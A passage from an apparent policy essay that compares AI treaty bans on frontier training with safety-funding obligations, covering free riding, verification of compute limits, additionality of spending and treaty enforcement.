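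States have less reason to free ride when their shared safety depends on whichever state does least. Suppose safeguards cost each of twenty states 4.5 units, and each gains 10 if all twenty have them and nothing otherwise. A state that expects the rest to comply will comply too, because it would lose 10 by saving 4.5. But it should pay only if the chance that all nineteen others comply is above 45%. If each is 95% reliable, independently of the rest, that chance is about 38%, and a sensible government won't pay. If each is 96% reliable, the chance rises to 46%, and the government will pay. Slightly better checking could therefore make the whole agreement work, which is an argument for funding verification.

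Having fewer parties would also help. Only a handful of countries have the chips to train frontier models, so a limit on training could start with those countries. In Barrett's model, two states can always cooperate fully, because c/b then lies between one and two, so a stable agreement includes both. This is encouraging for a deal between the United States and China, provided that the benefits are shared as the model assumes and no third country is close behind.

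### When one state would pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. Suppose a safety research programme costs 60 and is worth 80 to the largest state and 6 to each of nineteen others. The largest state will fund it without a treaty, and the others will receive benefits worth 114 without paying. If the programme costs 100, no state will fund it alone, although it is worth 194 in total. An agreement is useful only in this second case. If the states could agree on shares, the largest might pay 75 and the others 25 between them, and all would gain.

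The United States and China are the obvious candidates to pay alone for AI safety, since both have large economies and advanced developers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might also provide safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. They warn that governments acting separately could intensify the race between them, losing some of the benefit.

A state that would gain from paying alone may still hold back in the hope that another will pay first. According to the review of *Why Cooperate?*, best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied for this reason. A state that does pay may buy only what it needs itself. In a chapter for the task force, Barrett notes that researchers developed effective vaccines for global diseases but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. A rich country that funds tests of AI models might similarly concentrate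 on its own languages and power grid.

Companies are unlikely to make up the shortfall either. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers do too little safety research because they must pay large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance as part of the remedy.

Even if governments were equally willing to pay, proposed AI treaties might concentrate on restrictions, partly because funding doesn't require a treaty. A country can fund research on its own, as several did when they set up AI safety institutes, but it cannot put safeguards on another country's models without that country's agreement. If individual states were already paying enough, leaving out a funding clause would do little harm.

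### A danger line that nobody can locate

A ban may also seem easier to keep because it can state an exact limit. Whether the limit helps depends on what states know about the danger it is meant to prevent. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested a version of this question in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment in which students played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to twenty chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every group member 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players could propose a target and announce non-binding pledges beforehand.

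In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone gives 15 chips, the group just reaches it, at a cost of €6 per player. A player who then withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short, so nobody has a reason to defect.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with equal probability. Within that range, each additional chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent return, the contributor gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from that chip, so the group would do best to contribute all 200. But each player would do best to keep the expensive chips and hope the others contribute theirs.

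The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, did not have the same effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). With these payoffs, contributing an expensive chip is worth the cost to the contributor only if the range is narrower than about sixteen chips. Groups' behaviour changed at a similar width. They often avoided disaster when the range was narrower and almost never did when it was wider.

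Frontier AI looks more like the wide-range case. No one knows how much computation would produce a system beyond human control, and the lowest and highest starting thresholds in the proposals described earlier differ ten-thousandfold. A treaty can set its limit at exactly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the danger need not begin there. A government that lets a company train at 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> will probably not cause a disaster by doing so, like the player who keeps back one chip. An exact limit makes a breach easier to define, but it does not give states the selfish reason to comply that they would have if they knew where the danger began. The students in the uncertain version of the experiment could also agree on an exact target, and they still failed to prevent the loss.

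The chips could represent either money or restraint, so the experiments do not favour one kind of commitment over the other. They suggest that research into where the danger begins could strengthen a ban, and one rich state could pay for that research alone. However, the research would have to greatly narrow the range of points where the danger might begin before incentives changed. Governments have more at stake than students playing for a few euros, and they can watch one another for years. The results are therefore better evidence about the incentive than about how often real negotiations would fail.

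### How much safety is worth buying

States underpay if they spend less than the safety is worth to them jointly, but few people have tried to estimate that amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones did so for the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. He also compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

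In his model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The person gives no weight to future generations. Without safety spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

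Jones has little confidence in any single set of assumptions, so he ran ten million simulations in which they varied. The initial risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in about a third.

Those zeros appear because, in Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and even a 1% risk of extinction would not justify any spending.

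Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk reduction the model assumes per dollar, and added that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's formula, more spending never increases the risk, but in reality some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

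Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts two of Jones's benchmarks. Jones values extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths, which may not be how people see it. He also uses spending on Covid-19, but much of that protected the spender, whereas a government that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everybody. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly lowered their own risk, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

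She also notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. His representative person pays for everyone and counts the benefit to everyone, but a government acting alone faces a different calculation. Suppose "a year's GDP" in the model means the whole world's. A state with a tenth of the world economy that gives up the same share of its income buys about a tenth as much safety. The product in Jones's condition falls from 3 to 0.3, and the state does best to spend nothing. A state with half the world economy would have a product of 1.5 and would still pay something. The break-even share is about a third by this approximation and about a quarter by Jones's exact formula. The United States, with roughly a quarter of world output at market prices, would be near the break-even share, and every other country would be below it. This is a rough extension of the model, but it shows how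 spending that is clearly worthwhile for the world can cost nearly any government acting alone more than it gains.

### The asteroid comparison

Chevalier uses asteroid defence to test what governments actually pay for shared safety. It is close to a pure best-effort good, because one successful deflection saves everyone in the asteroid's path. By her calculation, the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022, an American spacecraft changed the course of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city.

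Chevalier estimates that this work reduced each American's risk of dying in such a disaster by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, or about 4,000 expected deaths avoided among 340 million people. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, the government implicitly valued each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest over the same horizon. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier calls her figures rough and says that counting continuing costs or an unexpectedly successful mission would raise the implied value of a life.

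Free riding can explain why most countries leave asteroid defence to the United States. It does not easily explain why the United States spends so little, since the calculation counts only American lives and nobody else was likely to pay to protect them. The public is not opposed either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not take on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, which would weaken the pressure on politicians to spend more. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion.

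Jones also assumes that advanced AI will be developed and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer. This leaves out the alternative that matters most for a treaty, which is not developing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes that option. It too finds that very large safety spending is usually justified, but in some cases its representative person would rather not have the technology at all. If safety research turned out to be ineffective and the danger were high, a government could reasonably prefer a ban to a research budget even if no other country were free riding.

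## How a breach is detected

Barrett's model assumes that states keep their promises once they join an agreement. Real governments have to check whether others comply, and they might prefer prohibitions if a broken ban were easier to spot than a missing payment.

To verify a ban on training models with more than X operations, an inspector has to establish that no group of chips anywhere in the country has put more than that into one model. A requirement to report every model above X demands less of developers but almost as much of the inspector, because an unreported training run is as hard to find as a forbidden one. To verify a commitment to spend Y a year on safety research, the inspector can start with the government's accounts. These show whether money left the treasury, but they are less reliable evidence that it paid for safety, and they don't show whether the government would have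 spent it anyway.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten say that policing a training limit involves three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and watching what monitored chips do. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the limit is lowered.

A state would declare most of its chips on joining, so the difficulty is finding the ones it leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it located the buildings that house 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

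Satellites can find some undeclared data centres. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Smaller clusters are harder to spot because 1,000 chips need only the sort of chillers used by a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

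The table shows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP proposed in the MIRI draft and the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The times scale up the earlier figure of one week for sixteen H100s to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and assume that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

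| H100s in the cluster | Visible sign, if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial chillers | 11 days | About 30 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | About a day | About 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site | About 3 hours | 16 weeks |

A violator would need either several years or a site that is hard to conceal to exceed the higher limit, but could exceed the lower one in under two weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, but this made the limit much harder to police. Even at the higher limit, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. However, they rely on a single public analysis of what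 satellites can detect, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Because data centres are so hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. The supply chain makes this easier because it depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to an approved data centre.

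*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a way to check that a chip has not been moved. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. By one estimate, a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

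### Watching what the chips do

Once the chips are in known buildings, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes that the owner hand over cryptographic commitments, short strings that lock the owner into one version of the data without revealing it. Inspectors can then choose parts of a declared training run and repeat them in a neutral data centre that both sides have secured. If the results don't match the commitments, the declaration was false.

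A second check is for work that the owner did not declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a site's total computation from instruments such as power meters and comparing it with the declared jobs. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a week. If its declared jobs add up to 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> and the meters indicate that the chips ran at full capacity, the owner has to explain the other 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Five such weeks would provide enough computation for a secret run at the MIRI draft's limit.

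Little of the equipment for detecting a breach is ready. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres and monitor their power supply. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. Software can recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training.

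Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, such as taps on the network cables, which they think engineers could deploy after as little as several months of focused effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to record a cluster's data traffic. Someone would still have to work out from this raw evidence whether the rules allowed what the chips did. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round both kinds of device until research advances substantially. Until then, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These methods need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

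Koopmanschap and Barten nonetheless consider monitoring known sites technically sufficient, because inspectors could cut the power to any chips they cannot verify. Inspectors can already confirm that a chip is off, but they can't yet reliably confirm what a running chip is doing. A near-total halt is therefore currently easier to verify than a limit that lets most AI work continue, but it would require states to give up far more.

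### What a training limit misses

A state could also comply fully with a training limit and still gain the capabilities the limit was supposed to prevent. Ansari lists four routes that other researchers have identified. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose. It can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one (distillation), or train a small model below the limit and enlarge it afterwards. It can also spend more computation on each answer, which isn't training. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training addresses fine-tuning.

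Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but the technique is improving, and it would weaken any detection system that relies on finding large buildings.

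Research on algorithms is the widest gap, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore restricts research separately. But this research doesn't need large facilities that inspectors could spot, so they would have to interview people and judge which of their projects pointed towards superintelligence. That would require interpreting intentions, whereas inspectors could check another of the treaty's bans by counting.

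### A billion dollars, or three hundred million

A duty to spend can be checked from accounts, without satellites, but the accounts may not show how much of the spending is new. Suppose a state pledges $1 billion a year for AI safety. At the end of the year, its published accounts show exactly $1 billion under that heading, and an auditor with access to the receipts confirms every payment. But $700 million of it is an existing cybersecurity programme that the finance ministry has moved to the new heading. Spending on the two purposes together has risen from $700 million to $1 billion, so only $300 million is new.

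Additionality is the question of whether pledged money is new or would have been spent anyway under another label. The state in the example has not necessarily lied. If the cybersecurity programme stops thieves from stealing dangerous models, it does make AI safer, and the state would comply with a treaty that required only a level of spending. But a treaty meant to increase safety work would have achieved less than a third of what it appeared to.

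Even the figure of $300 million depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the treaty. If parliament had been about to cut the cybersecurity programme by $200 million and kept it only because of the treaty, the treaty accounts for $500 million. If the government had already planned to spend the extra $300 million, the treaty accounts for none of it. Spending records cannot show which is true. Negotiators could set a baseline, such as average spending over the previous three years, and require an increase above it. An auditor can check the increase, but this rule rewards states that neglected safety before the treaty and gives no credit to those that started early.

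Outsiders had trouble checking a similar promise from a company. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the research team's work, that the team never received the promised computing power. The public learned this from insiders, and inspectors would depend on the same kind of source to find a secret training run.

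### Two totals for the same year

In climate policy, governments have argued for years about how to count promised funding. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks the goal at the donors' request. Its report *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives a total of $136.7 billion for 2024. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a method note for the charity Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), estimates the real value for that year at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion.

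Most of the difference comes from loans. According to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*, loans made up $69 billion of the $106 billion in public money reported for 2024. The OECD counts a loan at its face value, while Kowalzig and colleagues count only the part the lender in effect gives away, which is the face value minus the present value of the expected repayments. In 2024 that part averaged about 34% for governments' concessional loans, which have easier terms than the market offers. For some development banks' ordinary loans it was negative, because the lender could expect a profit.

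The two methods also treat mixed purposes differently. Donors' own rules for projects in which climate is a secondary aim count anywhere from 30% of the cost to all of it, so a donor might report the full value of a $100 million concessional loan for a road that includes some flood protection. Kowalzig and colleagues would generally count 30% to 50% of the project, and then only the 34% of that which is a gift, or $10 million to $17 million. They also exclude export credits and private investment that public money has attracted. The OECD includes both, and Eurodad objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that export credits mainly benefit companies in the donor countries.

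Kowalzig and colleagues do not accuse the OECD of miscounting. Its figures follow the method that developed countries chose, and the parties never agreed on a definition of climate finance. Oxfam's lower total measures the donors' financial effort, which is closer to what most people understand by a promise to give money. The OECD's total better measures how much finance reached climate projects on any terms.

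Neither method tests whether climate money is additional to existing aid. If a government closes a foreign health programme and gives the same money for solar panels, both totals go up. The 1992 climate convention promised "new and additional" resources, but the campaign group 350.org warns of climate finance "repackaged from shrinking aid flows" in a statement carried by Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024*.

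An AI safety pledge would invite the same arguments. A state might contribute time on its chips and value it at the full market price, even if the chips would otherwise have been idle. The data might also arrive late. The OECD does not expect to have the data for 2025 before 2027. If an AI treaty used similar reporting, its parties would learn of a shortfall only after developers had released another generation or two of models.

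### What counts as safety research

Climate donors can agree on what counts as a solar panel, but AI safety research has no such clear product. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, suggested that many of the field's own tests did not measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, for dozens of language models, and then checked how closely each safety test followed that score.

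Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models did better, for example, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Other tests showed little connection with capability, and on some, more capable models did worse, for example because they knew more that could help somebody build a weapon. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

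The problem of additionality also arises inside the laboratory. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, developers will raise it for commercial reasons, and a government that pays for the improvement buys something it would have received free. An inspector therefore cannot accept a better score as evidence that safety money made the difference. Research that raises such a score may still be useful, since a model that makes fewer errors is safer in some uses.

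Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to measure a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. The test first uses neutral questions to establish which answer a model normally gives, then puts the model under pressure to say something false. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A fund could favour research that improves results such as honesty, which greater capability alone does not improve. Experts would still have to judge each grant, and developers can train a model to do well on any test whose contents they know.

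### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence that prohibitions are not always easier to check than spending, even though spending is hard to interpret. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

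Breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention are hard to detect partly because the treaty permits work with dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes. The same fermenter may be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector who found one would have to establish what it was for. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Governments could raise the same objections to inspections of AI data centres.

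The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is an imperfect guide to AI agreements. It shows how a ban can fail without inspections, but some bans can be inspected, as the later Chemical Weapons Convention provides. A frontier training run is also easier to detect than a weapons laboratory because it uses far more power and specialised equipment. Smaller clusters are harder to detect, and a ban on AI research would be harder still to check because research can need very little of either.

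### Which commitments can be checked

Bans and payments are both easiest to check when the clause specifies a physical or financial quantity, and hardest when it depends on the purpose of an activity. Among prohibitions, a high limit on training compute is the best candidate for verification, because most large sites are visible and few factories make the chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations would also require a nearly complete register of the world's chips.

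The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as very difficult to verify now and only partly verifiable after those five years. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An inspector in the command post would see an officer approve each strike whether or not the officer was relying on the machine.

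Of the payments, a contribution to a common fund is the simplest to check. The fund's records show what each member owes and has paid, so members can identify a late payer within days. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources verifiable today, partly because shared institutions normally tell their members how they use the money. Domestic spending is the next easiest to check, provided that the treaty lists what qualifies, much as NATO's members need a common definition of defence spending for their target. A promise of *additional* domestic spending is much harder to check, because it requires comparing actual spending with an estimate of what the member would have spent without the treaty.

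A common fund only partly solves that last problem. A state can pay its full contribution on time and cut its own safety laboratory's budget by the same amount, and the fund's accounts would not show the cut. But the fund would still have the money, and one board would apply a single definition of safety research to all of it.

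## What happens when a state breaks its commitment

A state that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it expects no penalty. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in the title of a 1961 article on arms control, "After Detection—What?" A common fund makes late payers easy to identify, but that does little to deter late payment if the fund's members don't penalise it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

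Game theorists analyse this choice with a model of repeated dealings. In a simple version, a state can break its commitment for a one-time gain, G. The others find out with probability p, and if they do, they stop cooperating with it for good. Continued cooperation would have been worth v a year to the state. Governments usually care less about later years, so the model multiplies next year's v by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's by δ², and so on. The lost years add up to δv/(1 − δ), and the state keeps its commitment if

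G ≤ p·δ·v/(1 − δ).

Suppose G is 10, v is 2 and δ is 0.9. The lost cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 9, and the state breaks its commitment. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 14.4, and the state keeps it. The break-even chance is about 56%. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until it is caught.

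Better detection cannot make up for a short-sighted government. With δ at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the lost years are worth only 8, less than the gain of 10 from cheating, so the state cheats even if it is certain to be caught. The threat is also weaker if the others suspend cooperation only temporarily. Even with δ at 0.9 and an 80% chance of detection, the suspension has to last twelve years to outweigh the gain.

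For a limit on training, G is the commercial or military lead that a forbidden model would bring, and v is what the state gains each year from its rivals' restraint, minus what it loses through its own. For a safety fund, G is the contribution the state saves by defaulting, and v is what the fund's work is worth to it each year, minus that contribution. If a state owes 1 a year and the fund leaves it 2 better off, one default saves 1 but forfeits 18 in future benefits, given certain detection and a δ of 0.9. This implies that states should keep promises to pay far more readily than promises not to train, but it assumes that the other members would close the fund over one missed payment.

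A forbidden model might also leave the violator with little need for anyone's cooperation, which would reduce v just when the others wanted to use it as a threat. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents that obey treaties, describes a similar problem with promises to share the benefits of AI. A country that is behind may doubt that the leader will still keep such a promise once its lead is very large. A duty to hand over resources therefore has the same problem.

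### Answering a breach in kind

A commitment to restraint seems to have an advantage over a commitment to pay because the parties can enforce it themselves. If one of two rivals exceeds a shared training limit, the other can resume the training it had stopped. This response needs no court and reduces the violator's lead. It also benefits the retaliating state's own companies, which makes the threat credible.

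Treaty law supports this kind of response. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party to a two-state treaty may suspend or end it after a material breach by the other. In a larger treaty, any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run by a major power could meet that test, but one member's unpaid bill probably would not.

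Retaliation works less well in a common fund. Suppose twenty states each pay 1 a year, and each payment brings every state 0.2 in benefits. One state stops paying and still receives 3.8 from the other nineteen payments. If the nineteen withhold their money for a year to punish it, the defaulter loses that 3.8. Each of the nineteen also loses 3.8 in benefits but saves its payment of 1, for a net loss of 2.8. Their combined loss is about 53, far more than the defaulter's.

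In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who argued that states rarely retaliate by breaking a treaty themselves, partly because the response "cannot be specifically targeted" and harms countries that have complied. However, his objection is to retaliation in general, so it also applies to prohibitions if everybody benefits from the restraint.

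Proponents of a frontier training limit have in mind a case where retaliating against a breach also harms the state that retaliates. Suppose a rival breaks the limit, and resuming training would win back commercial and military advantages that a state values at 6 but add a risk of catastrophe that it counts as a loss of 8. Retaliating would leave the state 2 worse off, and the violator can work this out in advance. If the state put the added risk at only 3, it would retaliate. The threat is therefore least believable from the governments that worry most about the danger, which are also the ones that wanted the treaty most.

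A government might still resume training because it fears a rival's lead more than it fears the technology. MIRI expects that states unsure they can stop a forbidden project might abandon the agreement and join the race. That prospect may deter some violators. But if it fails to deter one, the punishment is the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas if a safety fund fails, its members lose only the fund's work.

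A prohibition can more plausibly enforce itself when the main danger is a rival's advantage. A government that gave up a type of autonomous weapon could build it again to restore the balance if a rival broke the agreement. When the system itself is the danger, building a second one makes matters worse, and the parties have to rely on a penalty that falls mainly on the violator, such as sanctions or the loss of access to chips. They could use either penalty against a state that had not paid its contribution, so prohibitions lose much of their supposed advantage over funding obligations when the stakes are highest.

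In *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (2003), Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach later examined how states choose between such responses. When countries harm one another in similar ways, they tend to rely on reciprocity within the issue, each holding back as long as the others do. When the harm runs mostly one way, as from an upstream country to a downstream one, the victim can't retaliate in kind. It tends to use coercion if it is stronger than the perpetrator and to offer a reward if it is weaker.

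All three situations could arise with AI. The United States and China can each endanger the other, so a bargain between them would probably begin with reciprocity. They could coerce a small country that hosted a forbidden data centre. A country with no frontier developers cannot retaliate by resuming training and has little power to coerce Washington or Beijing, so it would need allies or something to offer. A side payment could therefore partly replace a penalty, although poorer countries could hardly afford one large enough to change a superpower's policy.

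### Whether good compliance is good news

Governments mostly seem to keep even the many treaties that have weak penalties or none. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) thought it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply, but doubted that anyone could measure this. They asked how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

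Chayes and Chayes argue that a state need not join a treaty that conflicts with its interests. Once it has joined, officials follow the treaty's rules much as they follow other rules, because reopening every decision takes time and anyone who proposes an outright violation must work hard to persuade colleagues. Chayes and Chayes think breaches are often not deliberate. A government may have misread a vague clause, or it may lack the staff and money to do what it promised. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and prefer help with money and expertise, more openness, and better ways of settling disputes.

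Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered this school of thought three years later. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that treaties require little. The relevant measure is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation.

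In the paper's example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them together. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With δ at 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat to return to the old tariffs can sustain a deeper cut.

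Cold War arms treaties fit this account fairly well. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Later treaties made real cuts with little formal enforcement, which counts against the argument. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to tell how much those treaties changed. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

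States could also comply perfectly with a limit on AI training because negotiators set it above anything that companies planned to build, or with a duty to spend on safety because every member already spent that much. Even full compliance with a rule that looks demanding may achieve little. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. An AI treaty would run the same risk if its compute threshold were too high.

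Some states might still break an AI agreement because they are unable to comply. A poor country might fail to register its chip clusters on time because it had no agency to do so, or fall behind on its dues after a currency crisis. Punishing it would not provide the agency or the money. But the few countries able to train frontier models also have some of the world's most capable governments. Downs and colleagues make a similar objection about fisheries, where the main violators were often rich states that could have monitored their own fleets.

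### What changed the behaviour of oil tankers

The history of oil pollution at sea shows that compliance can depend heavily on the choice of obligation and penalty. From 1954, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge. Ships at sea were hard to watch, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which empty tankers carry for stability. The new tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect, according to a study by Mitchell that Downs and colleagues cite.

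An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate or bar it from port. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. These changes raised both p and the expected loss. The penalty also hurt the offending ship without requiring any law-abiding owner to pollute the sea in return.

In this case, a requirement to spend money on equipment worked better than a limit on harmful behaviour. The parallel with a funded safety obligation is imperfect because shipowners paid, not governments, and because buying a tank is easier to confirm than paying for useful research. But it shows that states can enforce an expensive duty when they control something the payer needs, such as access to ports. For AI developers, that might be chips or access to a large market.

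### What studies of treaties have found

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that tried to measure what treaties achieved. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Their data included 53 treaties and 199 estimates of effects. They rated only two of the 82 studies at serious risk of bias.

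Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that enforcement was the only one of four design features under negotiators' control that seemed able to improve results. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with success.

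Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* explains that the researchers counted a treaty as having an enforcement mechanism if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. The repeated-dealings condition suggests why transparency alone might not help. Openness raises p, but if the violator loses nothing when others find out, its expected loss is still zero.

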